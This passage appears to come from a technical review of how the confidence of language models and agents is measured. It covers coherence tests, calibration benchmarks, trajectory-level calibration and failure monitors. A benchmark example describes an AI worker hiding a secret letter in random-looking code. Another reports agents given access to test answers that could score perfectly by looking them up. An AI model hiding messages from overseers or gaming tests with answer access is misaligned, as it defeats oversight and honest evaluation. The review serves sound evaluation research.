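|---|---|
| If exactly one of several answers is right, their probabilities sum to one | 1911: 0.4. 1912: 0.7. Any other year: 0.2. (Total: 1.3) |
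| The probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one | "The bridge opened in 1912": 0.7. "The bridge did not open in 1912": 0.6 |
| A claim is never more probable than a claim it implies | "She was born in Paris": 0.6. "She was born in France": 0.5 |
| Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the confidence unchanged | "Who wrote the report?" Smith: 0.9. "Who is the report's author?" Smith: 0.7 |

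Researchers call probabilities that follow such rules coherent. A violation sets a minimum for the total error. In the bridge example, the errors in the two numbers must add up to at least 0.3, whatever the true probability is, but we can't tell which number is wrong. A system that accepts every claim with confidence above 0.5 would accept both claims.

Passing these tests means much less than failing them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a model that has to estimate which of three labels applies to a text. If it always gives 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each "not this label", it passes all their tests, but its estimates give no information about the text.

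Recent models rarely break the simplest form of the implication rule. On 50 English items in *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never rated "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The worst of the five models, Mistral Large, made this error 10% of the time.

### Three sources of confidence under the same tests

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found many more violations with questions that take two steps to answer. They call their set of tests C1, or CoherenceBench in an abstract for the ICML conference.

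The main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and three sources of confidence: verbalized confidence, the true-or-false self-check, and sampling agreement over 16 answers. It used 1,500 items from each of three data sets. SimpleQA has hard factual questions, ParaRel has facts phrased in different ways, and MuSiQue has two-step questions such as "Where was the director of this film born?"

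| Measure | Verbalized | Self-check | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the total confidence in all sampled answers | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Average gap between confidence in the full question and the product of its two steps | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

In the implication test, the model received the correct answer to the first step of a two-step question and had to answer only the second. This should be easier than the full question, so confidence should not fall. When confidence was measured by sampling agreement, it fell on 31.0% of questions.

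Scores stuck near 1 did much better on this test, with violations on only 4.9% of questions. But a model that always reports 1.0 can't break the implication rule, because its confidence never falls. It also passes the rewording test, and it passes the product test because 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0. It fails only the test that adds up its confidence in competing answers. Verbalized confidence came close to this extreme, totaling about 6 per question when the correct total was 1.

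Sampling agreement also passes one test automatically, because its scores are shares of a single set of samples and so always sum to one. A fair comparison of confidence sources needs a mix of tests that no source can pass automatically, along with a measure that a constant score fails, such as AUROC.

### How much of the 31% could be sampling noise?

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. Suppose that with unlimited samples, a model's agreement on the second step would be 0.80. If its true agreement on the full question is no higher, it obeys the implication rule, but 16 samples of each will often suggest otherwise:

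| True agreement on the full question | Apparent violations |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 29% |
| 0.70 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 7% |

A coherent model could therefore come close to the reported rate if the first-step answer typically raised its agreement by only five points. There is no apparent violation when all 16 samples agree on both questions, so the contribution from noise depends on how agreement varies across the questions and can't be determined from the 31% figure alone.

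Small samples also exaggerate agreement when a model has many competing answers. If ten answers are equally likely, each has a true share of 0.10, but the share of the most common answer among 16 samples will average more than 0.20. This probably affects the full questions more because they are harder, which would add to the apparent violations.

Matta and colleagues compared 4, 8 and 16 samples on six models. With more samples, calibration error fell from 0.436 to 0.339, while the difference in confidence between reworded questions rose from 0.438 to 0.508. They conclude that the violations come from the models, not from sampling noise. But the comparison didn't include the implication test, so it doesn't show whether noise explains the 31% violation rate. A direct check would draw two sets of 16 answers to the same question and count how often the first set has higher agreement than the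 second. If the violation rate is no higher than that frequency, a coherent model could have produced it.

The test can also count a factual error as an inconsistency, and more samples would not fix this. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to a film's director being a famous person born in Cincinnati, so it answers "Cincinnati" with high confidence. The tester then reveals that the director was someone obscure and asks where that person was born, and the model's confidence drops to 0.3. The model was wrong about the director, but its probabilities don't contradict each other. High confidence on the full question should carry over to the second step only if the model already assigns high probability to the correct first-step answer. Some of the 31% may therefore be ordinary factual errors.

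Results for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%. Their standard errors of 7 to 9 points imply that each rate was calculated from only about 14 to 40 questions, which is too few to rank the models.

According to the abstract, common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged. But in the paper's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, step-by-step reasoning lowered calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and the gap in the product test from 0.244 to 0.144, while barely changing sensitivity to rewording.

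### Separating noise from contradiction

Li and colleagues measured the noise directly by asking every question twice. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items with three possible labels each. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one, but Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. From the differences between repeated answers, they estimated that a coherent model with the same noise would be off by 0.013, so most of the error did not come from noise.

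They also located the calibration error without using the correct answers. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the average probability for claims of the form "the label is X" should be 1/3. Jev's average was 0.380, so it overestimated these claims by 4.7 percentage points on average.

The average miss also depended on how the researchers extracted confidence. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, it was 0.293 when they used the probability of the first output token and 0.122 when they used the probabilities written in the model's response. The first-token method gave low probabilities to both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while the written probabilities were more often high for both.

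Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models with a rule that links several probabilities. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a factory will close, and the prompt describes their past accuracy. From this evidence, the probability that one paper is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if that paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

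0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Each model gave these probabilities in separate conversations. Potash compared the model's direct answer with the total implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Potash asked some items in three wordings to separate contradictions that persisted across wordings from those that did not. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 on the log-odds scale (where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5). After a correction for wording noise, the typical persistent gap was 0.28 for Gemini but 0.11 for GLM, which is not clearly different from zero. Averaging repeated answers would probably help GLM more than Gemini. These estimates have wide margins of error because they rest on only 83 comparisons per model.

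The items also had exact correct answers, so Potash could check whether contradictions correlated with errors. They did in every model, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates of the same probability can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. A large gap is a reason to distrust an answer, but replacing the answer with the calculated total is not a reliable fix, because the total was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases.

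### Changing the wording and changing the answer

*Calibration Is Not Enough* uses three scores to measure how confidence responds to changes in wording and in meaning:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across ten versions of the instructions, counting only answers with the same meaning.
- **Stability** is 1 minus the average standard deviation across sampled answers with the same meaning, using the largest such group for each question.
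- **Sensitivity** compares the largest group of answers with the smallest. It is the average difference in confidence between the two groups, minus the average difference within the largest group, with any minus sign dropped.

Suppose a model answers "1912" eight times and "1913" twice. If every "1912" has confidence 0.9 and every "1913" has 0.4, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.5. If all ten answers have confidence 0.9, stability is still 1 but sensitivity is 0.

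The study compared ten confidence methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. These are average results for five of the methods on science questions:

| Source of confidence | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True-or-false self-check | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
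| Probe that reads only the question, P(IK) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the end of the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

The probe that takes only the question as input has zero sensitivity by design, because its output can't change with the answer. Verbalized confidence can change with the answer but hardly does. Neither would be much help to a system that generates several answers and picks the one with the highest confidence.

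A good method can still have low sensitivity. If both answers are wrong, it should give both low confidence, so the difference will be small. The score also ignores direction, so a method that gives 0.4 to the right answer and 0.9 to the wrong one scores as well as one that does the reverse. AUROC would reveal that mistake, but it requires labels.

The high robustness scores also apply only to small changes to the instructions, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question", while the questions stayed the same. When Matta and colleagues reworded the questions, sampling agreement in their main experiment changed by 0.163 on average. Much of that could be noise, since two sets of 16 samples with a true agreement of 0.80 differ by about 0.11 on average. *Calibration Is Not Enough* leaves out sampling agreement because its tests also rely on comparing several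 answers.

### Questions with a known probability

If a bag holds 30 red marbles and 70 blue ones, the probability of drawing red is 0.30. If a model outputs 0.40, we know from that one question that it is off by ten percentage points. With ordinary right-or-wrong labels, we would need about 80 draws to distinguish an error of that size from chance.

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences to complete in which the correct probabilities could be calculated from the numbers given. When a person drew from 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, but the correct figure was about 50%. Other models tended to choose a colour based on whether it came first or second in the sentence.

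This result concerns how often a model would write "red", not how probable it would say red is. A model that always names the more likely colour could still state the odds correctly. The models are also two years old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) asks the model for the probability itself. The data set, Sys1Cal-v1, contains 365 items based on 92 problems. Some items state the probability outright. Others require the model to work it out from counts, combine events, or update a probability after new evidence. The same problem can appear as a table, a ratio or a paragraph, or with irrelevant details added.

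Porcedda asked Jev about each item in three formats. The average error was 0.08 for a yes-or-no question, 0.11 for a ten-level scale from "completely false" to "completely true", and 0.24 for a choice between "True" and "False". Rewriting a problem in an equivalent form changed the answer by 0.04 on average in the yes-or-no format and 0.10 in the choice format. A user who tests one format and deploys another could therefore get much worse probabilities.

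Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third option, "uncertain", which the choice format leaves out. A correction based on this idea cut the average error in the choice format from 0.24 to 0.12. The paper also reports an error of 0.07, but that calculation lets Jev answer with a range, 29 points wide on average, and counts only the distance from the true probability to the range. The results fit a hidden option but, as Porcedda says, don't prove that it exists inside the model.

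### Learning the odds from examples

Many of these problems test arithmetic. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary prediction by hiding the rule that produces the outcomes. Models read short memos about invented cases and estimate whether a paper will be accepted, a company will default, or an AI worker has leaked a secret letter. They also see 25 similar memos with their outcomes and can try to learn the rule from them.

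The leak case shows how the exact probability is calculated. A worker decides with probability 1/2 to leak a letter by placing it at a set position in a random-looking code. The memo says only that the secret letter is one of *m* possibilities, and the letter at the set position is one of them. A leak would produce that particular letter with probability 1/*m*, and chance would produce it with probability 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

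(1/*m*) / (1/*m* + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + *m*).

For eight possible letters, this is 26/34, or 0.765. The model has to infer from the examples which position matters.

Dai and colleagues scored 16 models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero only when the two match exactly. If the true probability is 0.765 and the model assigns 0.90, the score is about 0.077. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average score on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best on the other two tasks.

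More examples did not always help. On paper acceptance, going from no examples to 50 improved Jev's score from 0.248 to 0.203 but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. With one outcome per case, such a change would be hard to tell from luck.

Researchers can also use known probabilities to test the measures themselves. Dai and colleagues estimated the multicalibration error (the largest calibration error across many groups) of the true probabilities. The correct value is zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, as we would expect from the noise floor. They also gave some AI agents access to the test answers. These agents could score 100% by looking up the answers, but when measured against the true probabilities, their average accuracy was below the best that anyone could achieve from the memos.

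### From artificial questions to real ones

A failure on these tasks shows that a model misuses evidence in its prompt, and the same fault could affect its answers to real questions that come with similar evidence. Success is less informative, because a model could solve every urn problem correctly and still be overconfident about facts it half remembers. When someone asks who won an award in 2010, the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's memory, and the question gives no information from which to calculate the right probability. The memos in *ProbabilityBench* also use fixed templates and invented rules, so they are much less messy than real case files.

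For coherence tests, the best evidence on real questions comes from forecasting, where the answers eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended earlier tests by Lukas Fluri and colleagues to ten rules. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, and counted it only if it was at least as serious as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation test on 58% of questions from forecasting sites.

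Forecasters with fewer contradictions generally had better Brier scores, but the correlation varied by rule and question set. One rule says that the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters who violated it more did slightly better on the news questions. The study covered few forecasters, and stronger models may be better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions, so ranking models by coherence alone would be risky.

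Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to follow a chosen consistency rule. This reduced violations of that rule but did not consistently reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Removing a contradiction can make an individual forecast worse. Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The simplest repair subtracts 0.15 from each, giving 0.55 and 0.45. If the claim's true probability is 0.9, the total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.245, but the error in the claim's own confidence rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

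Coherence tests are therefore more useful for finding suspect answers than for correcting them. A tester can run them on unlabeled live questions, then have people check the answers with the largest contradictions. Those answers are not a random sample, so the tester should keep them out of the data used to measure calibration.

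## Testing confidence over multi-step agent tasks

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads what they return, and decides what to do next. The full sequence of steps it takes on one task is called a trajectory.

At each step, an agent can estimate the probability that the current step is right (step confidence) and the probability that the whole task will succeed (trajectory confidence). Step confidence is calibrated if steps with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines trajectory calibration separately for each step number. For example, 90% of tasks with a trajectory confidence of 0.9 at step 5 should eventually succeed.

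### Why a test for single answers is not enough

A single-answer test assumes that each answer has a label and that answers are independent. Both assumptions often fail for agents. Opening the wrong web page may be harmless or may ruin the search, and the tester may not know which until much later. The steps also depend on each other because an agent acts on its own earlier output, so a wrong date in step 2 can end up in the search query in step 3.

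The mix of unfinished tasks also changes. By step 20, most of the easy tasks have finished, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

Some of the uncertainty in an agent task comes from outside the model. If a fare database returns yesterday's price, an agent can reason correctly and still book the wrong flight. Token probabilities and probes measure the model, so they may not reveal that a plausible tool result is wrong. To separate the model's uncertainty from the tool's, a tester can hold the tool results fixed and resample the model, then hold the request fixed and repeat the tool call. Repeating the call only works for actions that can safely happen twice, which excludes sending an email. A tool that returns the same wrong price every time will also look reliable, so it helps to check a second source.

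Tools can also change the model's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so. The paper suggests this is because search results are noisy, whereas running code gives clear feedback. The model's calibration without tools may therefore be a poor predictor of the agent's calibration.

### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated task

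Calibrated confidence in each step of a task doesn't determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps and succeeds only if all of them are right. Each step is right 90% of the time, so a confidence of 0.9 in each is perfectly calibrated. If the steps succeed or fail independently, multiplying gives the task's success rate, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten always succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 90% of the time. If every attempt contains exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the ten, the task never succeeds.

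For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With both rates at 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ.

For longer tasks, Lin and colleagues use the probability q_k that step k succeeds when all earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact success rate, and each one is

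q_k = p_k + ρ_k√(p_k(1 − p_k))√((1 − R)/R).

Here p_k is the overall success rate of step k, R is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ_k is the correlation between step k succeeding and all earlier steps having succeeded. The last factor grows as R falls, so the same correlation has a larger effect later in a task. In the ten-step example, a constant ρ_k of 0.2 raises the task's success rate from 35% to 52%.

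This calculation doesn't apply to agents that can repair a mistake, because their tasks can succeed despite a wrong step.

Multiplying an agent's own confidence in each step compounds small errors. If the agent reports 95% confidence in each of ten independent steps but gets each right 90% of the time, the product is about 60%, while the actual chance of getting all ten right is about 35%.

Lin and colleagues measured the effects of both overconfidence on single questions and correlation between errors. They gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated mathematics or trivia questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions but 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over a chain. Errors showed signs of correlation only for mathematics questions in one conversation, and that correlation (0.089) was weak enough to be chance, given that the study tested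 four conditions. Even there, overconfidence on single questions raised the product by 0.468, while the correlation accounted for a difference of only 0.048. However, because the questions were unrelated, errors had little opportunity to spread from one to the next.

Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where each action changes what the agent can do next. The simulator includes a planner that computes the distance to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no mistakes, but the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, multiplying gave 14%, and the actual rate was 27%.

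The correlation depended heavily on how a correct step was defined. Across repeated attempts at the same game, it was 0.035 under a lenient definition and 0.395 when a step had to bring the agent closer to the goal. Reports of step calibration should therefore state which definition they use.

### Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE

A tester can avoid step labels by asking for trajectory confidence at several points and comparing it with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues call each such point a checkpoint. Their Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) is the usual ECE with one row per checkpoint:

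TC-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of checkpoints in bin b, n is the total number of checkpoints, confidence_b is the average confidence in the bin, and success_b is the share of its checkpoints that belong to tasks that eventually succeeded. An earlier measure, in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), first reduces each trajectory to one number, such as its last or average confidence, so it can't show how calibration changes during a task.

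Pooling all the checkpoints can still hide errors that cancel. Suppose an agent reports its confidence at steps 1 and 10, and it is always 0.6. Of 100 tasks, 70 succeed, so the agent is underconfident by 10 points at step 1. At step 10, 50 tasks are still running and 20 of them will succeed, so it is overconfident by 20 points. The average success rate over the 150 checkpoints is 0.6, so TC-ECE is zero.

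Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap and the number of tasks at each step. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole trajectories, not single checkpoints. If the agent normally stops or asks for help when its confidence is low, the tester should turn that behavior off, since it would change which checkpoints the agent reaches.

### Late overconfidence in four models

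Besides the question chains, Lin and colleagues ran agents on HotpotQA and ALFWorld. The 300 HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and agents had up to six steps to search and answer. In ALFWorld, they had up to 50 steps. After each step, the agent gave its confidence in that step and in the whole task (trajectory confidence). The table shows the signed gap for trajectory confidence, where positive values mean overconfidence.

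| Model | Task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in the task, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, "late" means steps 41 to 50, when most of the remaining tasks were about to fail. The models did not lower their confidence enough to reflect this.

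For Qwen2.5-32B, only the signed gap showed that the error changed direction. The TC-ECE of 0.125 did not show this change, and neither did computing ECE separately at each step. The highest per-step ECE was 2.3 times the pooled value, but small groups would produce a ratio of about 2.2 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's step confidence was too low throughout the task, by 0.225 early on and 0.311 near the end. Evidently, we can't infer much about the calibration of one kind of confidence from that of the other.

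Only small models were tested on the long tasks, but overconfidence also appears in stronger ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where they succeeded 22% to 35% of the time. All three overestimated their chance of success, both before starting and after finishing.

### Comparing confidence with the step number

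As a baseline, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic model that predicted success from the step number alone.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

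In ALFWorld, the step number was better than confidence on both measures. Llama's AUROC was far below 0.5, so its confidence tended to be higher on tasks that failed. The HotpotQA differences for Qwen2.5-32B could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Gemini's confidence ranked tasks better than the step number did, but its TC-ECE was much worse, at 0.248.

The TC-ECE comparison favours the baseline because it learned from labelled attempts at the same kind of task and the agents did not. When Lin and colleagues used labelled attempts to recalibrate Llama's confidence, its TC-ECE fell below 0.001. But the recalibrated estimates had an AUROC of 0.498, so they were little better than giving every task the average success rate.

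The ALFWorld AUROCs are also hard to interpret. The step number predicts failure well partly because slow attempts reach the 50-step limit. But operators often need to know which of two tasks at the same step is more likely to fail, and the step number can't show that.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) proposes a more informative test, which compares confidence between successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step. This removes the effects of task difficulty and step number. Most of the recorded data had only one attempt per task, so Hathidara instead adjusted statistically for step number and output length. After this adjustment, the confidence of a small, untrained Qwen model (7 billion parameters) had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.53 in three simulated environments, so it added almost nothing to those two variables.

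A baseline must use only information available while the task is running. Adding the final number of steps raised one baseline's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645, but that number isn't known until the task ends. Measuring progress as a percentage of the finished trajectory has the same problem.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, predict success from the whole trajectory. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), converts the token probabilities from every step into 48 features:

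- 19 describe how confidence changes during the task, such as its largest drop between steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how stable the token probabilities are.
- 5 describe length, including the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

A logistic model combines the features into one probability of success. One version keeps all 48, and the other drops those that contribute little. Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks with up to 500 tasks each, always scoring tasks that the model had not seen in training. A language model judged success and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. These are results for the smaller version on SimpleQA and two sets of expert-level questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam:

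| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The large drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam came mostly from lowering the scores, since AUROC barely changed. Temperature scaling of the last step's token probabilities left an ECE of 0.436, but it was a weak baseline because it can pull a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, and the agent failed most of these questions. A logistic correction with an adjustable constant would have been a fairer comparison.

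When Zhang and colleagues pooled seven benchmarks, the five length features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Both figures probably overstate how well HTC separates good and bad attempts at similar tasks, because recognizing which benchmark a task came from would also raise the AUROC. The smaller version of HTC had lower AUROCs on the individual benchmarks, from 0.644 to 0.816.

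HTC was sometimes well calibrated on new kinds of task. A version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 from training on HotpotQA itself. But a version trained on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 from training on that benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the version trained on GAIA, which had the better Brier score and AUROC. With 165 tasks and ten equally full bins, even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would have an ECE of about 0.09. Zhang and colleagues consider the general version's ECE highly promising.

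In a separate test, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared HTC with two methods that read the network's activations, using three open-weight coding models on three kinds of programming task with automatic checks of success. HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800. In all nine combinations of model and task, at least one of the activation methods had a better AUROC and Brier score. HTC has the advantage of needing only token probabilities.

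### What an operator can do during a task

The tested version of HTC needs a finished trajectory. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a version on partial trajectories to give early warnings, but have not tested this. During a task, an operator can use the agent's stated confidence and the step number. TC-ECE and the signed gaps, measured on past tasks, show how far to trust that confidence at each step.

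Early warnings of failure may be unreliable whichever signal the operator uses. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of research questions, most of which required long web searches. Stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no single signal exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Flagging tasks with confidence below 0.9 at the halfway point caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged tasks failed, barely above the overall failure rate of 62%.

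Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early confidence refers to a plan that the agent later drops. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, agents changed direction 8.5 times per task on average. Confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where the AUROC halfway through the task was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because their actions had lasting effects.

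Even an accurate monitor can do harm if acting on its warnings disrupts tasks that would have succeeded. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks would succeed without intervention, and the monitor flags 16 of the 20 failures and 16 of the 80 successes. If intervening rescues a quarter of the flagged failures and ruins half of the flagged successes, it saves four tasks and loses eight.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found that acting on an accurate monitor's warnings can make an agent less successful. With a monitor whose AUROC was 0.94, intervening lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected another's. On ALFWorld, where failures were common, intervening raised success by 2.8 points. They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before deployment. The harm from intervening late also matters, since an agent can easily close a file it opened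 by mistake but can't take back an email sent to the wrong person.

### What an operator can do after a task

Once a task is finished, an operator can use HTC or the agent's final confidence to decide whether to accept the result, send it to a reviewer or start again. Among the research tasks, 88% of those with a final confidence below 0.9 had failed, and these failures made up 76% of the total.

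Li and colleagues compared restarting such tasks with making the agent stop and reconsider mid-task whenever its confidence fell below 0.8. On each restart, they told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets.

The final confidence was still far too high, with an ECE of 0.34, so a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance of success. It worked as a cut-off because the scores ranked the tasks well. Restarting is also much easier after a web search than after a task that has changed files or sent messages, where the operator must first undo what the agent did.

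## Tracing the cause of a wrong confidence score

Once a tester has ruled out label errors and chance, a wrong confidence score may come from the extraction method, the wording of the request, the model's training, or a lack of useful information inside the model. The tester can't distinguish these causes with a single test, but often can by comparing two runs that differ in only one respect.

### Changing one thing at a time

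The extraction method is the easiest factor to isolate because the tester can score the same saved answers with several methods. Any difference in calibration then comes from the methods.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports such figures for two open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It measured confidence from the log-probabilities of the answer options, summed or averaged over each option's tokens, and from a true-or-false self-check with two prompts.

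| Source of confidence | ECE, Phi-2 | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probabilities | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Averaged log-probabilities | 0.134 | 0.383 |
| Self-check, default prompt | 0.064 | 0.339 |
| Self-check, alternative prompt | 0.080 | 0.320 |

Changing the self-check prompt moved the ECE by less than 0.02, while changing the method moved it by up to 0.26. For Phi-2, the self-check roughly halved the error, so the extraction method was a large part of the problem. For the DeepSeek model, no method got below 0.32, which points to something else. (If summing and averaging favour different options, the model's answer changes too, so the first two rows may not be a perfectly controlled comparison.)

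Turning reasoning on, switching to the base model or changing the temperature can change the answers as well as the confidence scores, so it helps to look at accuracy and average confidence separately. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and average confidence from 0.85 to 0.90. Overconfidence falls from 25 points to 10, but the whole improvement comes from better answers, since average confidence rose. To find out whether reasoning also improves the assessment of answers, the tester can have the model rate its confidence in each answer from both sets, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

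Temperature matters most for sampling agreement. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2, the first answer will make up, on average, 80% of the samples at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 67% at 2. Agreement that is too high at 0.5 may be about right at 1, in which case the temperature setting caused the error.

Before blaming any factor, the tester should run the baseline twice. If the scores from two identical runs differ as much as the scores from the two versions being compared, the comparison doesn't show that the factor had an effect.

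| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence is poor, but sampling agreement is good on the same questions | The stated number leaves out information that the model has | Score the saved answers with other prompts and a self-check |
| The answer's token probability is near 1, right or wrong | The reasoning has already settled the answer, or post-training has concentrated the probability | Turn reasoning off, then compare with the base model (open weights) |
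| Agreement is too high only at low temperature | The decoding setting | Resample at several temperatures |
| Samples agree on wrong answers | A misconception common to all the samples | Check an outside source (more samples won't help) |
| Confidence barely falls on harder questions | The score does not respond to difficulty | Compare average confidence and accuracy on easy and hard sets |
| Every method has an AUROC near 0.5 | Little information about accuracy inside the model | Train a probe on the activations (open weights) |

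### What instruction tuning and reasoning do to token probabilities

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared up to 20 open-weight models on science and mathematics questions. Where possible, they included a base model, an instruction-tuned version (post-trained to follow instructions) and a reasoning version from the same family. In the first of two experiments, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to that letter.

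In most families, the instruction-tuned models had a higher ECE than the base models. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, which Müller and colleagues call polarization. The Mistral models were an exception.

Polarization is worse than ordinary overconfidence, because nearly constant scores can't be used to rank the answers. ECE can still be low on easy questions. For example, a model with 97% accuracy and a constant score of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02.

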